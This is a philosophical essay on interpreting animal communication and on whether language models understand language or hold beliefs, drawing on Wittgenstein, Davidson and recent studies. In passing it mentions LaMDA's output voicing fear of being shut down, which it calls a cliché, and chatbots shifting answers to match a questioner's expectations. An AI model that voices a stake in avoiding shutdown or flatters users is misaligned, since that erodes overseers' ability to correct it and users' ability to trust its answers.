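Researchers can watch what living animals do when they call. Sperm whales exchange short rhythmic bursts of clicks called codas, mostly while socialising near the surface. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and her colleagues at Project CETI, which hopes to translate these calls, analysed 8,719 codas from about sixty whales near Dominica. That is only slightly more than the number of signs in all the surviving Linear A inscriptions.

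Earlier researchers had sorted the codas into about twenty types. Sharma's team found that they could describe each coda by four features: its rhythm, its tempo, whether the whale gradually stretched or shortened it over an exchange, and whether the whale added an extra click. They found 18 rhythms, 5 tempos, and at least 143 combinations of the four features. In 2025 the linguist Gašper Beguš and his colleagues reported that codas with the same timing can also differ in how their clicks sound, a little as the vowels "a" and "i" differ.

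A system with 143 combinations could distinguish 143 messages, but it may carry fewer, or none. A drummer can also vary rhythm and tempo, slow down gradually and add a beat without the extra beat referring to anything. The explorer in Wittgenstein's remark 207 heard sounds that seemed articulate but found nothing that regularly went with them. To find such a regularity in whales, researchers need to know what else is happening when a whale makes one coda instead of another. This is hard to discover because the whales spend most of their time hunting in the dark, often a kilometre down.

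Researchers know a little about how whales use codas. Groups of whales that associate with one another share a dialect of codas, and some codas seem to mark which clan a whale belongs to. Recognising these codas is like recognising an accent without understanding the words.

### Playing a call back

Researchers have tested what some animals' calls do by playing recordings of them. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler did this with vervet monkeys in Kenya and published the results in 1980. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The researchers played each call from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was near. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into the trees when they heard the leopard call. They looked up or ran for cover at the eagle call, and looked down around them at the snake call.

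The monkeys hear the recording with no leopard present, so they must be responding to the call. This does not show whether the call means "leopard" or "get up a tree". In the language of Wittgenstein's builders, "Slab!" is not exactly our noun or our order, since the builders have no other sentences to contrast it with. Likewise, the most exact translation of a vervet's call may be a description of when monkeys give it and what they do when they hear it.

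Experiments on Japanese tits have got further. These small birds use one call when they scan for danger and another to bring their companions closer. In 2016 Toshitaka Suzuki and his colleagues reported that birds scanned and approached when they heard the scanning call followed by the approach call, but seldom did either when the researchers reversed the order.

In an experiment Suzuki reported in 2018, he moved a stick like a snake while playing various calls to tits. The birds were much more likely to approach and inspect the stick when they heard their snake alarm. They rarely did so if it moved in some other way. The call seems to make them look for a snake, not just hop or flee by reflex. Davidson would still deny that a tit believes anything, but an interpreter could learn from the experiment what the call is about.

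In 2024 Michael Pardo and his colleagues trained a program on 469 African elephant rumbles to guess which elephant each rumble was addressed to. It was right 27.5 per cent of the time, against about 8 per cent in a control. They then played rumbles to 17 elephants, which generally approached the loudspeaker faster when the rumble had originally been addressed to them than when it had been addressed to another elephant. Both results suggest that the rumbles contain something like names, and the second doesn't depend on the program's guesses.

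The experimenters and these animals shared a world with snakes and leopards in it, and some idea of danger. The experimenters learnt the calls by patient observation, without having to live in a tree or feel what a vervet feels when an eagle passes over. They had to know which behaviour to look for, though, and monkeys running from a leopard are easy for us to interpret. We would find it harder to choose a test for a call about something we have never noticed.

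### An objection to translating animals

Sandis thinks that talk of translating animals is misleading even when the observations are correct. He discusses buttons that play recorded words such as "food" when a dog presses them. He grants that dogs have some grasp of these words, and compares their use of the buttons with how a child learns to say "I am in pain". In Wittgenstein's account, adults teach the child to use the words instead of crying, much as the dog presses a button instead of whining at its bowl.

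On this account, the button works because the dog and its owner already have a routine around the bowl. A whale and a marine biologist have no such routine. If a program printed "Where is my mother?" whenever a calf made a certain coda, we would understand the sentence through our own use of "mother", which involves surnames, birthday presents and arguments about bedtime. The calf takes part in none of this, so on Sandis's view of concepts, we would be attributing to it a concept of mother that it doesn't have.

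This is a good reason to distrust a fluent English translation of a whale's coda, but we may still be able to find out what the coda does. Evans-Pritchard had a similar difficulty with the Azande, and he often kept their words, such as *benge*, and explained them at length. A biologist could write a page about which whales make the coda, when they make it, and what the other whales do next. A reader might learn more from that page than from the translation "Where is my mother?"

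In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and her colleagues worked towards something like this for bonobos. They took 700 recordings and noted more than 300 features of the circumstances of each, including what the caller and its companions were doing. They needed these notes as much as the recordings, because they used them to place calls that occurred in similar circumstances near each other on a map of meanings. They then tested whether the meaning of a pair of calls depended on the meanings of its parts, and found four kinds of pair in which it did.

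### Can structure alone be enough?

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a computer could translate the calls from the patterns in the sounds alone, without any notes. Programs can already translate between some human languages after being trained on texts in each but few or no translations. The theory concerns when this might be possible for whales, which may not talk about the same subjects as we do or use anything like our grammar.

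The method considers a large set of candidate translators, each a different rule for turning codas into English. A language model trained on English estimates how plausible each translator's output is, and the method picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. Each translator must give different English for different messages, since otherwise one that turned every coda into "Good morning" would easily score highest.

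Suppose that each wrong translator has a one in ten chance of turning any given message into nonsense, while the right one never does. The chance that a wrong translator gets through 100 messages without producing nonsense is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If there are a trillion candidates, about 27 million wrong ones will remain after 100 messages, but after 350 the chance that even one remains is about one in ten thousand. Multiplying the number of candidates by a trillion would require only about 260 more messages to keep that chance the same, so the number of possible translators is less of an obstacle than it looks.

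Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of this kind for two simplified models of language and confirm them on artificial data. They conclude that translating animal communication may be feasible if it is complex enough. Complexity matters because wrong translations of a simple system can make as much sense as the right one. If an animal has four calls, we can pair them with four sensible English sentences in 24 ways, and every pairing makes sense.

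The guarantee holds only if the right translator is among the candidates, so English must be able to express roughly what the whales say. The language model must also score the correct translations as more plausible than the wrong ones. A whale might have good reason to mention the taste of the water many times a day, but a model of English might give a higher score to a wrong translation about the weather. Someone would then still need the notes to give the model information about what whales are likely to talk about.

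A 2025 result seems to show that structure alone can be enough for translation. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two models usually give quite different numbers for the same passage. Rishi Jha and his colleagues built a system called vec2vec that converts one model's vectors into another's without having both models' vectors for any passage.

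The system was trained on vectors that the two models produced from different passages. It learns to convert a vector from the first model into one that looks like the second model might have produced it, and to recover the original when converting back. It must also preserve the distances between vectors. For the best pairs of models, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors with their partners without a mistake.

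This impressive result shows that enough structure can match meanings without examples. But the models had all learnt from human writing, much of it similar and some of it probably identical. If people tend to mention umbrellas alongside rain and taxis, the models will all reflect this. The texts supplied the shared background that vec2vec relied on.

Earlier work suggests that matching words between languages without a dictionary depends heavily on having similar kinds of text. In 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić examined a method that worked well for English and Spanish when both collections of text came from the European Parliament. It failed almost completely when one came from the Parliament and the other from medical documents, even though English doctors and Spanish politicians share far more than people and whales do.

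### Messages for readers nobody has met

People have also tried to write for readers they know nothing about. In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to other planets. He began with arithmetic. A transmitter would send five pulses, a new signal and three pulses, then many similar examples, until the receiver guessed that the new signal meant "is greater than". After arithmetic and logic he introduced time, using a long pulse followed by its length in seconds.

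Freudenthal then described human behaviour through conversations between characters such as Ha and Hb. Ha asks Hb for the number that gives 10 when multiplied by 4. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies with the signal for "bad". Hb tries again with 5/2, and Ha says "good". The first answer was true, so the receiver can tell that "bad" does not mean "false". A human reader remembers a teacher who wanted fractions in their lowest terms. A receiver who had never been to school would need many more conversations to learn what Ha objected to.

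Arithmetic gives sender and receiver something in common without a shared way of life, but signals alone can't explain every word. The American writer Martin Gardner asked how we could explain "left" to distant beings if we could exchange only pulses with them and there was no object we could both see. They could swap left and right, and everything we had told them would still fit. In 1956 the physicist Chien-Shiung Wu began an experiment that showed that radioactive cobalt, cooled in a magnetic field, sends out more electrons in one direction than the other. If they had cobalt, we could tell them how to repeat the experiment and define "left" by the result, even if their bodies were nothing like ours.

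The Pioneer 10 spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1972, carries an engraved plaque with a man, a woman and a map of the solar system. Its designers used the hydrogen atom as a key, because hydrogen everywhere gives off radio waves about 21 centimetres long. They put the binary number for eight beside the woman to show that she is eight wavelengths tall, or about 168 centimetres. A line with an arrowhead runs from the third planet past Jupiter to show the spacecraft's path.

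In 1972 the art historian Ernst Gombrich pointed out that the arrowhead on the Pioneer plaque would mean nothing to beings who had never had anything like bows and arrows. We follow arrows so easily that we forget we learnt to. He was right, but a finder wouldn't have to rely on the arrowhead. The designers drew a small outline of the spacecraft at one end of the line that shows its path, and whoever studied the plaque would presumably have the spacecraft itself to compare with the drawing.

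## Do language models take part in the human form of life?

A language model has our words but seems to lack a life, the reverse of a lion that could talk. It is an AI system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to converse and act. It can discuss grief, building stones or chess in fluent English, although it has never been a child, gone hungry or lost a friend. Does its command of our language give it a share in our form of life, or has it only learned to produce our sentences?

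Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how these systems learn. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "To be or not to", the model calculates how likely each token is to come next. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to make "be" more likely, and repeats this process over up to trillions of words. Developers then train the model on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, since evolution selected birds for leaving offspring and birds can still build nests.

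### Wittgenstein on machines

Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes a notebook entry from June 1930 in which Wittgenstein wrote "Thinking is the use of symbols". By that standard a language model thinks, but perhaps a pocket calculator does too. A few years later, in a *Blue Book* passage that Livengood and Sytsma quote in *Empirical Investigations*, he compared "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" We are inclined to say that a machine can't have toothache, but not because anyone has examined machines and found none that did. He thought that talk of a machine thinking seems nonsensical, like asking what colour the number three is.

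The *Investigations* gives a reason for this. Techio, in *Seeing Souls*, quotes remark 281, where Wittgenstein says that only a living human being, and what "resembles (behaves like)" one, can be said to have sensations, see, hear or be conscious. A few remarks later he asks us to imagine a stone having sensations, which seems absurd, and then to look at a wriggling fly, where the idea of pain at once begins to make sense.

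In remark 359 Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and replies that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. When an objector insists that a machine surely can't think, Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He says that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think, though we also say it of dolls and ghosts.

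These remarks make the question depend on likeness to human beings but leave open how much likeness is enough. None of them limits what engineers might build. Friedland (2005), in *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap*, quotes another remark, that the concept of a living being is as indeterminate as that of a language.

A chatbot resembles us in conversation and in little else, which may matter more for applying a word like "pain" to it than a word like "understand". People show pain by crying out, limping and holding the place that hurts, and a chatbot does none of this. But people show that they have understood an order mainly by carrying it out or asking a sensible question about it, and a chatbot can do both.

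According to Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan concluded that people attribute beliefs and intentions to language models out of habits of speech rather than by justified inference. Shanahan has since suggested that we would have to spend time with such a system, in a world we share with it, before we could extend a word like "conscious" to it. This is close to Wittgenstein's view, since whether the word applies would depend on how we and the machine interact.

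### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers alone on separate islands, sending each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. She doesn't notice the change while they are chatting. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

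Bender and Koller also gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears, which weakens the story as a prediction. But Bender and Koller were making a claim about meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate. They held that nobody could learn this relation from language alone, because those intentions concern things outside language.

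Millière and Buckner survey the replies. One reply starts from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's observation that we can refer to people we know almost nothing about. Someone who has only heard that Feynman was a physicist can still ask when Feynman died, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name with the man. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model may belong to such a chain. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Some philosophers reply that a model's design can take the place of this intention, and others reply that repeating the name mechanically is enough.

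If this reply succeeds, a model's words refer to things much as the words in a library book do. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend a view of this kind but notice a difficulty. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters, invent a name for one part of it and go on using the name. No human speaker used that name first, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from people.

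Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that many words, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have no obvious object to refer to and get their meaning from their connections with other words. They add that text contains plenty of evidence of those connections. Millière and Buckner point out that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, also required connections with perception and action, which a system trained only on text lacks.

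### Patterns left by human use

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, think we can explain what models do without attributing understanding to them. Using a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whether it had had any experiences that seemed strange or unfamiliar. It answered that it had felt more anxious since the pandemic began and had had intrusive thoughts about the virus. It could produce this answer because many people had written about such feelings in similar words.

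Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove that many hands have shaped. The shape guides the next hand that uses it, but a motor could also move the glove with no hand inside. They apply this comparison to LaMDA, a Google model whose output described a deep fear of being shut down and led an engineer to believe it was sentient. The frightened computer was already a cliché by then. In the film *2001*, a computer says it is afraid as an astronaut disconnects it.

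This explains both answers well, and neither gives us much reason to believe that the system was anxious or afraid. But where a pattern came from doesn't determine what its user can do with it. Children first say "sorry" because adults prompt them to, and most learn much later to tell when an apology is due.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann also started from Wittgenstein, but was more hopeful about machines. According to *Alone Together* (Beran, 2026), Gubelmann argued in 2023 that language models still fell short of understanding, but that nothing in principle prevents them from mastering language, because mastery consists in use. The philosopher Ian Ground has suggested that we may need to distinguish use from usage. A record of the usage of "slab" would show that the word often follows "five" and seldom follows "purple", whereas its use in the builders' language-game is to get a stone from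 one place to another.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt similarly distinguishes co-text, the text around a word, from context, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purposes and much else. He discusses the computer scientist Christopher Manning's example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns something about the word when told that the instrument is like an oboe. Manning infers that models also learn meanings from connections between words. Durt replies that the person learns something only because she already understands "oboe". If she knew no Chinese and studied only Chinese books, she could learn which characters go together without learning what any of them meant.

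Nobody could memorise enough patterns to discuss any subject in Chinese without learning what the characters meant. We therefore have no experience of what Durt's reader would lack, even though the reader, like the woman who hears a foreign radio station, seems to have no way to learn the meanings. Durt himself thinks models do far more than parrot, because the patterns in co-text are connected to the situations in which people wrote it. In his view, models compensate remarkably well for missing context.

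### From words to deeds

The systems of late 2026 take in photographs, video and speech as well as text, use other programs as tools, and carry out tasks that would take a person many hours. Suppose somebody writes to one of them, "The booking form rejects birthdays before 1970. Please fix it." The system opens the files, changes a line and tries a birthday in 1962. The form still rejects it. The system writes that the database probably can't store negative dates, changes the database and tries again. This time the form accepts the birthday.

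Wittgenstein wouldn't call the sounds in remark 207 language, because they have no regular connection with what the people do. The messages of the system that mends the form do have such a connection. When it writes that it will change the database, it usually does so. An observer who couldn't read English could discover this by comparing its messages with its changes to the files. She could also try something like the gag Wittgenstein imagines, by preventing the system from writing anything down before it acts. Its work on difficult tasks would often get worse.

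The system has no hands, but Wittgenstein's criterion in remark 207 is regularity. Changing a file is an action with consequences, since a customer born in 1962 can now book a room.

Durt denies that being able to see or act would make a fundamental difference to a language model. If engineers added sensors and motors, he says, the model would only receive more co-text, data related to other data. This seems wrong about motors. The form accepts the birthday because of what the system did to the database, not because people usually write "accepted" at that point. The objection might also apply to humans, since a human brain receives only nerve impulses. Durt could answer that things matter to a baby before it learns any words. That difference is important, but it concerns what the baby needs and cares about, not whether its information arrives as text.

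In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) argues that language models do language without understanding it. Wallis imagines a child among Wittgenstein's builders who has learnt to carry a slab on hearing "slab", but doesn't yet think of the word as standing for a kind of thing. If the builder usually calls for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child may fetch the pyramid before he asks for it. The builder supposes the child knows he is making a tower, but the child may only remember what usually comes next. Wallis thinks that language models likewise pick up human practices, and sometimes fail because they have never taken part in them, as when a model that has never tasted glue recommends it on pizza.

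Wallis's contrast between doing and understanding doesn't fit Wittgenstein's view well. If the child brings the right stone whenever the builder calls, and looks again after bringing the wrong one, Wittgenstein would probably say that the child understands the call. But the child doesn't yet understand "slab" as we do, because we also use the word to count slabs, price them and complain about them.

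The comparison with the child also suits some systems better than others. Wallis says that a system's tokens can stand for its own activities, so it needs nothing else to connect them with the world. A model trained only on text has read about people carrying slabs but, unlike the child, has never carried any. A system that learnt partly by fixing programs and seeing whether they ran is more like the child.

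Even such a system shares only the work of the assistant in Wittgenstein's building example, and not the rest of his life. When the assistant goes home, he may want a wall that keeps out the wind, and this helps him see why a cracked slab won't do. The system that mends the booking form has never wanted a holiday, so it has no such help. It lacks most of the human way of acting that Baker and Hacker described, though it can politely decline an invitation in fifty languages. A human stranger, by contrast, shares our hunger and fear but may not know our manners.

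We could say that language models take part in many human activities without sharing the human form of life. They have fixed booking forms, for example, so it would be misleading to say only that they know *about* these activities, as a historian who has never fought a duel knows about duels.

### Who answers for what a machine says?

Fenoglio thinks that no increase in ability would make language models full participants. In what Fenoglio calls asymmetric communication, only people hold one another to standards. Only a person can make an answer count as correct or bear responsibility for it, and the answer has no standing until a person takes it up. If a chatbot invents a legal case and a lawyer cites it in court, the judge will blame the lawyer.

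Fenoglio draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that when we assert something we make a commitment, so that others may ask for our reasons and trust us less if we have none. Fenoglio says that good performance can never show that a system has made such a commitment, because making one depends on the system's position among others, not on its abilities. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that position.

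Fenoglio is right about who bears responsibility, at least for now, but the claim about correctness is less convincing. The system that fixed the form rejected its own first attempt when the test failed. A model may also flag an accountant's total as wrong, and he may check the figures and find that it is. He could have ignored the model, just as he could have ignored a colleague. People set the standards of arithmetic, as Fenoglio would say, but the accountant didn't set them any more than the model did.

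A lack of responsibility doesn't show a lack of understanding either. A three-year-old who says that the dog is in the garden understands what she is saying, although nobody would hold her legally liable if she were wrong. Her parents do correct her as someone who will one day be responsible for what she says, and people seldom treat a chatbot that way. Beran mentions that L. Abdel-Rahman has used Wittgenstein to criticise Brandom and the linguist Noam Chomsky for dismissing AI on the basis of too human a picture of intelligence.

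### A code that began without human words

Fenoglio's condition about uptake is particularly hard to apply to programs that signal only to one another. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used small neural networks that had not been trained on any human text, because a language model's signals might always echo human conversation.

Two of these agents play a game of ten steps. Each has a private number (0, 1 or 2), which it sees only at the start, and a second number from 0 to 5, called its context. At every step it may send its partner one of six signals or stay silent, and it chooses two actions, one based on its own private number and one based on its partner's. To find the right action for the partner's number, it must add that number, its own context and the step number, divide by three and take the remainder. If the partner's number is 2, the context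 is 4 and the step is 1, the sum is 7 and the right action is 1. An agent that doesn't know its partner's number can only guess, and will be right a third of the time.

The signals mean nothing at first. Training rewards both agents when their actions are correct, but doesn't specify which signal should go with which number. Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs. With signals, the agents chose the right action for the partner's number 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without them.

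No two pairs arrived at the same code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, the signals gave almost no benefit on average. In 51 of the 90 combinations, the signals did harm because the receiver interpreted a signal as the wrong number.

Each agent also received an echo of its last signal, which the environment garbled a quarter of the time, and every signal carried a small penalty. When the echo didn't match the signal an agent had chosen, the agent was more likely to signal again. Wu and Xiao trained other pairs with different feedback to find out why.

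| What an agent received back | Gain in accuracy from signalling (percentage points) | Extra chance of signalling after a mismatch (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last signal | 54.2 | 23.1 |
| Nothing | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| A signal it had sent in another game | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Its own and its partner's last signals, unlabelled and in random order | 52.2 | 23.5 |

The agents learnt to communicate in every version, but they reacted to a mismatch only if the feedback was about what they had just sent. In the version with unlabelled signals, a change to the partner's signal raised the chance of signalling by only 7 points, so the agents had learnt to tell which signal was their own. The repeated signal also made the receiver about 8 points more accurate, on average, than an unrelated signal would have.

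Wu and Xiao tested whether the agents merely repeated themselves whenever they detected an error. They changed an agent's private number in the middle of a game and garbled its echo. In the four pairs where they could tell the possibilities apart, the agent almost always sent the signal for its new number, rather than its old signal or the garbled one.

Wu and Xiao think the code meets the conditions for a language-game. The agents use the signals regularly, the receiver's success or failure provides a public standard of correctness, and the signals are part of a joint activity. Wu and Xiao leave open whether the agents follow a rule or only act in accordance with one. The code does satisfy remark 207, because an agent's signals are regularly connected with what its partner does.

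A form of life is much harder to find among these agents. Hacker asked whether Wittgenstein's soldiers hunt in silence, but the agents don't hunt, eat or do anything else between games. The builders train their children, but once Wu and Xiao finish training a pair, its weights are fixed and neither agent can teach its code to a newcomer. In contexts that had not come up in training, the agents' signals still carried the right information, but their actions were hardly better than guesses. Wu and Xiao also chose the rewards, so the agents succeed or fail by a standard that matters only to the researchers.

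The experiment counts against one constitutive claim, that a sign can have a use only among creatures who share the human form of life. It is compatible with the weaker claim that signs need some shared activity, since the agents have one. It also shows that people can work out a code without taking part in the activity it is used for. Wu and Xiao recorded the private numbers, altered the agents' signals and watched what the agents did, much as researchers played alarm calls to vervet monkeys. But they had designed the game, so they already knew what the signals could be about. Someone who found the agents running on an abandoned computer would have to discover that first.

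### Understanding us, and being understood

A language model might understand us well even if we understood it badly, or the reverse. The historian of duelling shared the human form of life with the duellists, so her success doesn't show how well an interpreter without it would understand the same documents. A language model comes close to being that interpreter. Given a stiff note from 1820, it can usually identify whether the note is a challenge and what apology might satisfy the writer.

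This is strong evidence that an interpreter can say what people mean without living as they do. One could object that the model only produces what someone who understood the note would write. Whether that objection succeeds depends partly on whether a model has beliefs. The model's interpretation also depends on the writing of many people who shared the human form of life and explained their quarrels to one another.

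Being at home with people is a separate question. Beran describes asking ChatGPT to recommend music with the "melancholic euphoria" he heard in a song by the band Stereolab. ChatGPT described the song in general terms like "dreamy", and its suggestions mostly missed the point. Beran's friends also make bad suggestions, but then he laughs, teases them and plays another record, and sometimes they discover something together. He attributes the difference to trust rather than to any special mental equipment his friends have, because people who trust one another can keep talking before they know quite what they are talking about.

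Wittgenstein similarly thought that we treat a friend as someone with a mind, rather than holding the opinion that he has one. He calls this "an attitude towards a soul", and *Human Beings and Automatons* quotes his remark that it makes no sense, so far, to say of a friend "I believe he is not an automaton". Beran thinks we may still lack the concepts and imagination to take such an attitude to chatbots, though he makes no prediction about what they will be able to do.

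He says himself that his conversations are anecdotes, and many of them were with older models. Some people do grieve for chatbots, and Beran mentions a 2025 paper that treats this grief as a derivative case of an attitude towards a soul. Taking this attitude to a chatbot doesn't show whether it understands anybody, because children take much the same attitude to dolls. But the attitude can affect whether we keep talking to the chatbot long enough to find out.

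A model can be hard to understand because it uses our words. Wittgenstein told Sraffa that people mislead us by looking so alike, and a language model's similarity to us in speech misleads us in a comparable way. When LaMDA produced a sentence about a fear of being shut down, any English speaker could say what the sentence meant, but it was much harder to say what, if anything, it revealed about LaMDA.

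A language model's mistakes can be as puzzling as its confessions. In remark 143 Wittgenstein distinguishes a pupil who copies numbers in a random order from one who makes the same mistake every time, though he adds that there is no sharp line between the two. J.-C. Pelland and his co-authors argue, according to Beran, that language models' mistakes look random to us because we lack the shared background we would need to find a system in them. The mistakes often do look random at first. In 2024, chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, a mistake that few people who could spell the word would make. It makes more sense to someone who knows that the model receives the word as a few tokens, not as ten letters. She doesn't have to read in tokens herself to see why a model might miscount, and she can test her explanation by typing the word with spaces between the letters.

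## Would Davidson's interpreter find beliefs and meanings in a language model?

Someone who explains a chatbot's miscount of letters by the form in which it receives words is doing part of what Davidson's interpreter does. She has found a mistake and asked what information the speaker had, just as Kurt's interpreter did with the lawn sprinkler. Whether she could also find beliefs and meanings that belong to the machine depends on what Davidson required of a speaker. In two papers from 1990, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, but he denied that conversation alone could show that one did.

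### What Turing's interrogator could not see

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is the woman. Davidson simplified the test by leaving out the woman and asking only whether the hidden object is thinking.

Suppose the machine answers in good English and seems to know about the world. Davidson accepts that some thought must be responsible for the answers, but that thought might be the programmer's. Somebody who knew about dogs could have set up the machine to connect the word "dog" with other words, and it would then give sensible answers without meaning anything by them. The interrogator can't rule this out, because he never sees the machine deal with a dog.

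Davidson's objection was that the test shows too little behaviour, not that it considers only behaviour. He would have applied triangulation to the machine too, by bringing it into the open so that the interrogator could see how its words varied with things they could both observe.

In the other paper he asked which features of a person we could remove without removing thought. He thought origin and material made no difference. If he learnt that his friend Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. Size and shape would matter only if they interfered with communication.

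Davidson also asked what we would have to add to a computer for it to have beliefs. A computer of that time could print that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. He thought it would need a great many other beliefs to know this, and it didn't know what a flight was, where Turin was or that Tuesday was a day of the week.

A language model can now explain what a flight is, describe the route from Turin to its airport and rebook a passenger who has missed the plane. If it lacks beliefs, the reason is no longer that it can say too little about related subjects, such as Tuesdays. But Davidson also made a demand that is harder to meet by adding information.

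### Swampman and the need for a history

Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman nevertheless means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, because he didn't learn them by interacting with the things the words stand for. He would need time to acquire a history of such interactions.

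Many people find this hard to accept. *What really lives in the swamp* describes the opposite intuition, that such a creature would obviously see, plan and wonder. Part of Davidson's claim is easy to grant, since Swampman can't remember a wedding he didn't attend. But Swampman could also add 17 and 25, and it is unclear what past encounter with numbers he would need to do so. He also encounters a road, several trees and a front door on his way to the house, so he soon has some history with ordinary objects.

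An interpreter who met Swampman would find nothing wrong with him, so Davidson's demand for a history is a claim about what having thoughts and meanings requires. With machines, history also matters as evidence. We can safely assume that a human being who says "That's a dog" learnt the word from dogs or from people who knew them, but we can't assume this about an artefact. Davidson concluded that we could still understand an artefact's mind, if it had one, but would have to watch it for longer.

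Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history. Davidson said that a thought about squid must somehow trace back to squid, and a model's sentences about squid do, through the writing of people who have caught, cooked and dissected them. Most of us got our beliefs about giant squid in much the same way, but we already had experience of water and animals, which a model trained only on text lacks. Davidson also warned that any computer that can say "That's a dog" must depend on somebody's knowledge of dogs, and that this may not be enough to credit the computer with that knowledge.

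He didn't say how much more would be enough. A system trained on photographs of dogs has a more direct connection to dogs, because dogs helped cause the photographs. A system that has repaired thousands of computer files and seen the results has a still more direct connection to files. On Davidson's view, such a system might have a better claim to thoughts about files than about dogs.

### Dennett's intentional stance

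Dennett asked for less than Davidson did. *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* (Koťátko, 2025), a Czech paper on Davidson and language models, quotes Dennett's instructions for taking what he called the intentional stance. You decide to treat an object as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

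This works well for a chess program. If I attack its queen, I expect it to move or defend the queen, although I know nothing about its code. It also works for a thermostat, but we gain very little. I can say the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but I could predict its behavior just as well from knowing about the switch.

Interpretationism is the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that are best made sense of by attributing them. Davidson and Dennett both held a version of it, but Dennett's is much more permissive. Dennett didn't require a believer to have a history, so Swampman could have beliefs right away. He also didn't require a believer to know what a belief is, so the dog barking up the wrong tree could have them.

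By Dennett's standard, chatbots seem to have at least some beliefs. If I tell one that I am a vegetarian and later ask what to cook, I can predict that it won't suggest chicken by assuming that it believes what I told it and is trying to help. I couldn't make that prediction by looking at its billions of numerical weights.

### Interpreting a model from nothing

Davidson's interpreter had to work out what Kurt meant without knowing German. Someone who uses a chatbot in English assumes from the first reply that its words have their ordinary English meanings. Davidson pointed out that a machine's English sentences might mean something quite different to the machine, or nothing at all.

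We could start from nothing by giving the model to an interpreter who knows no human language and showing her only the numbered tokens that models use to handle text. If the model can exchange only text, she can learn which numbers tend to follow which, but she is no better off than scholars studying Linear A, an undeciphered script. Davidson's complaint about Turing's test fully applies to her.

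Suppose the interpreter can now show the model pictures and watch it work on a computer. She shows it a dog, then a cat, then a dog behind a fence, and notes which numbers it outputs. One number keeps appearing with dogs. Another sequence regularly comes just before the model deletes a file. When the model applies the dog number to a wolf, she can understand the mistake. After a few thousand trials she would probably have what Hollis called a bridgehead, without relying on our habit of reading whatever looks like English as English.

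The interpreter would have more trouble finding out which sentences the model holds true. Kurt said yes when he thought it was raining, but a chatbot may say yes because the questioner seems to want that answer. She could test for this by asking the same question twice, appearing to expect a different answer each time. If the model's answer changes to match her expectations, she has learnt that it adjusts its answers to the questioner, but not what it believes. People also say yes to be polite, but seldom about obvious facts, such as whether there is a dog in front of them.

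### The network, the conversation and the character

Kurt has one body and one life, so his interpreter never has to work out who is speaking. With a language model, there are at least three candidates for the speaker: the trained network, whose weights normally stay the same while people use it; a single conversation; and the character that appears in the conversation. That character is usually a helpful assistant, but the user can ask for a different one, such as a pirate.

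The network is a poor candidate for the speaker Davidson's interpreter is trying to understand. It may call one user Anna and another Boris at the same moment, and argue for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next. An interpreter who treated all this as one person's speech would find so many contradictions that, on Davidson's view, she should stop. A pirate played by the assistant is more consistent, but when he says that he has buried gold on Tortuga, he believes it only within the fiction, as Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer. If the user ends the game and asks whether there is any gold, the assistant will say that there isn't.

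The assistant in a single conversation therefore seems the best candidate for having beliefs. It keeps track of what the user has said and usually corrects itself when something doesn't fit. But many of these beliefs would last only as long as the conversation.

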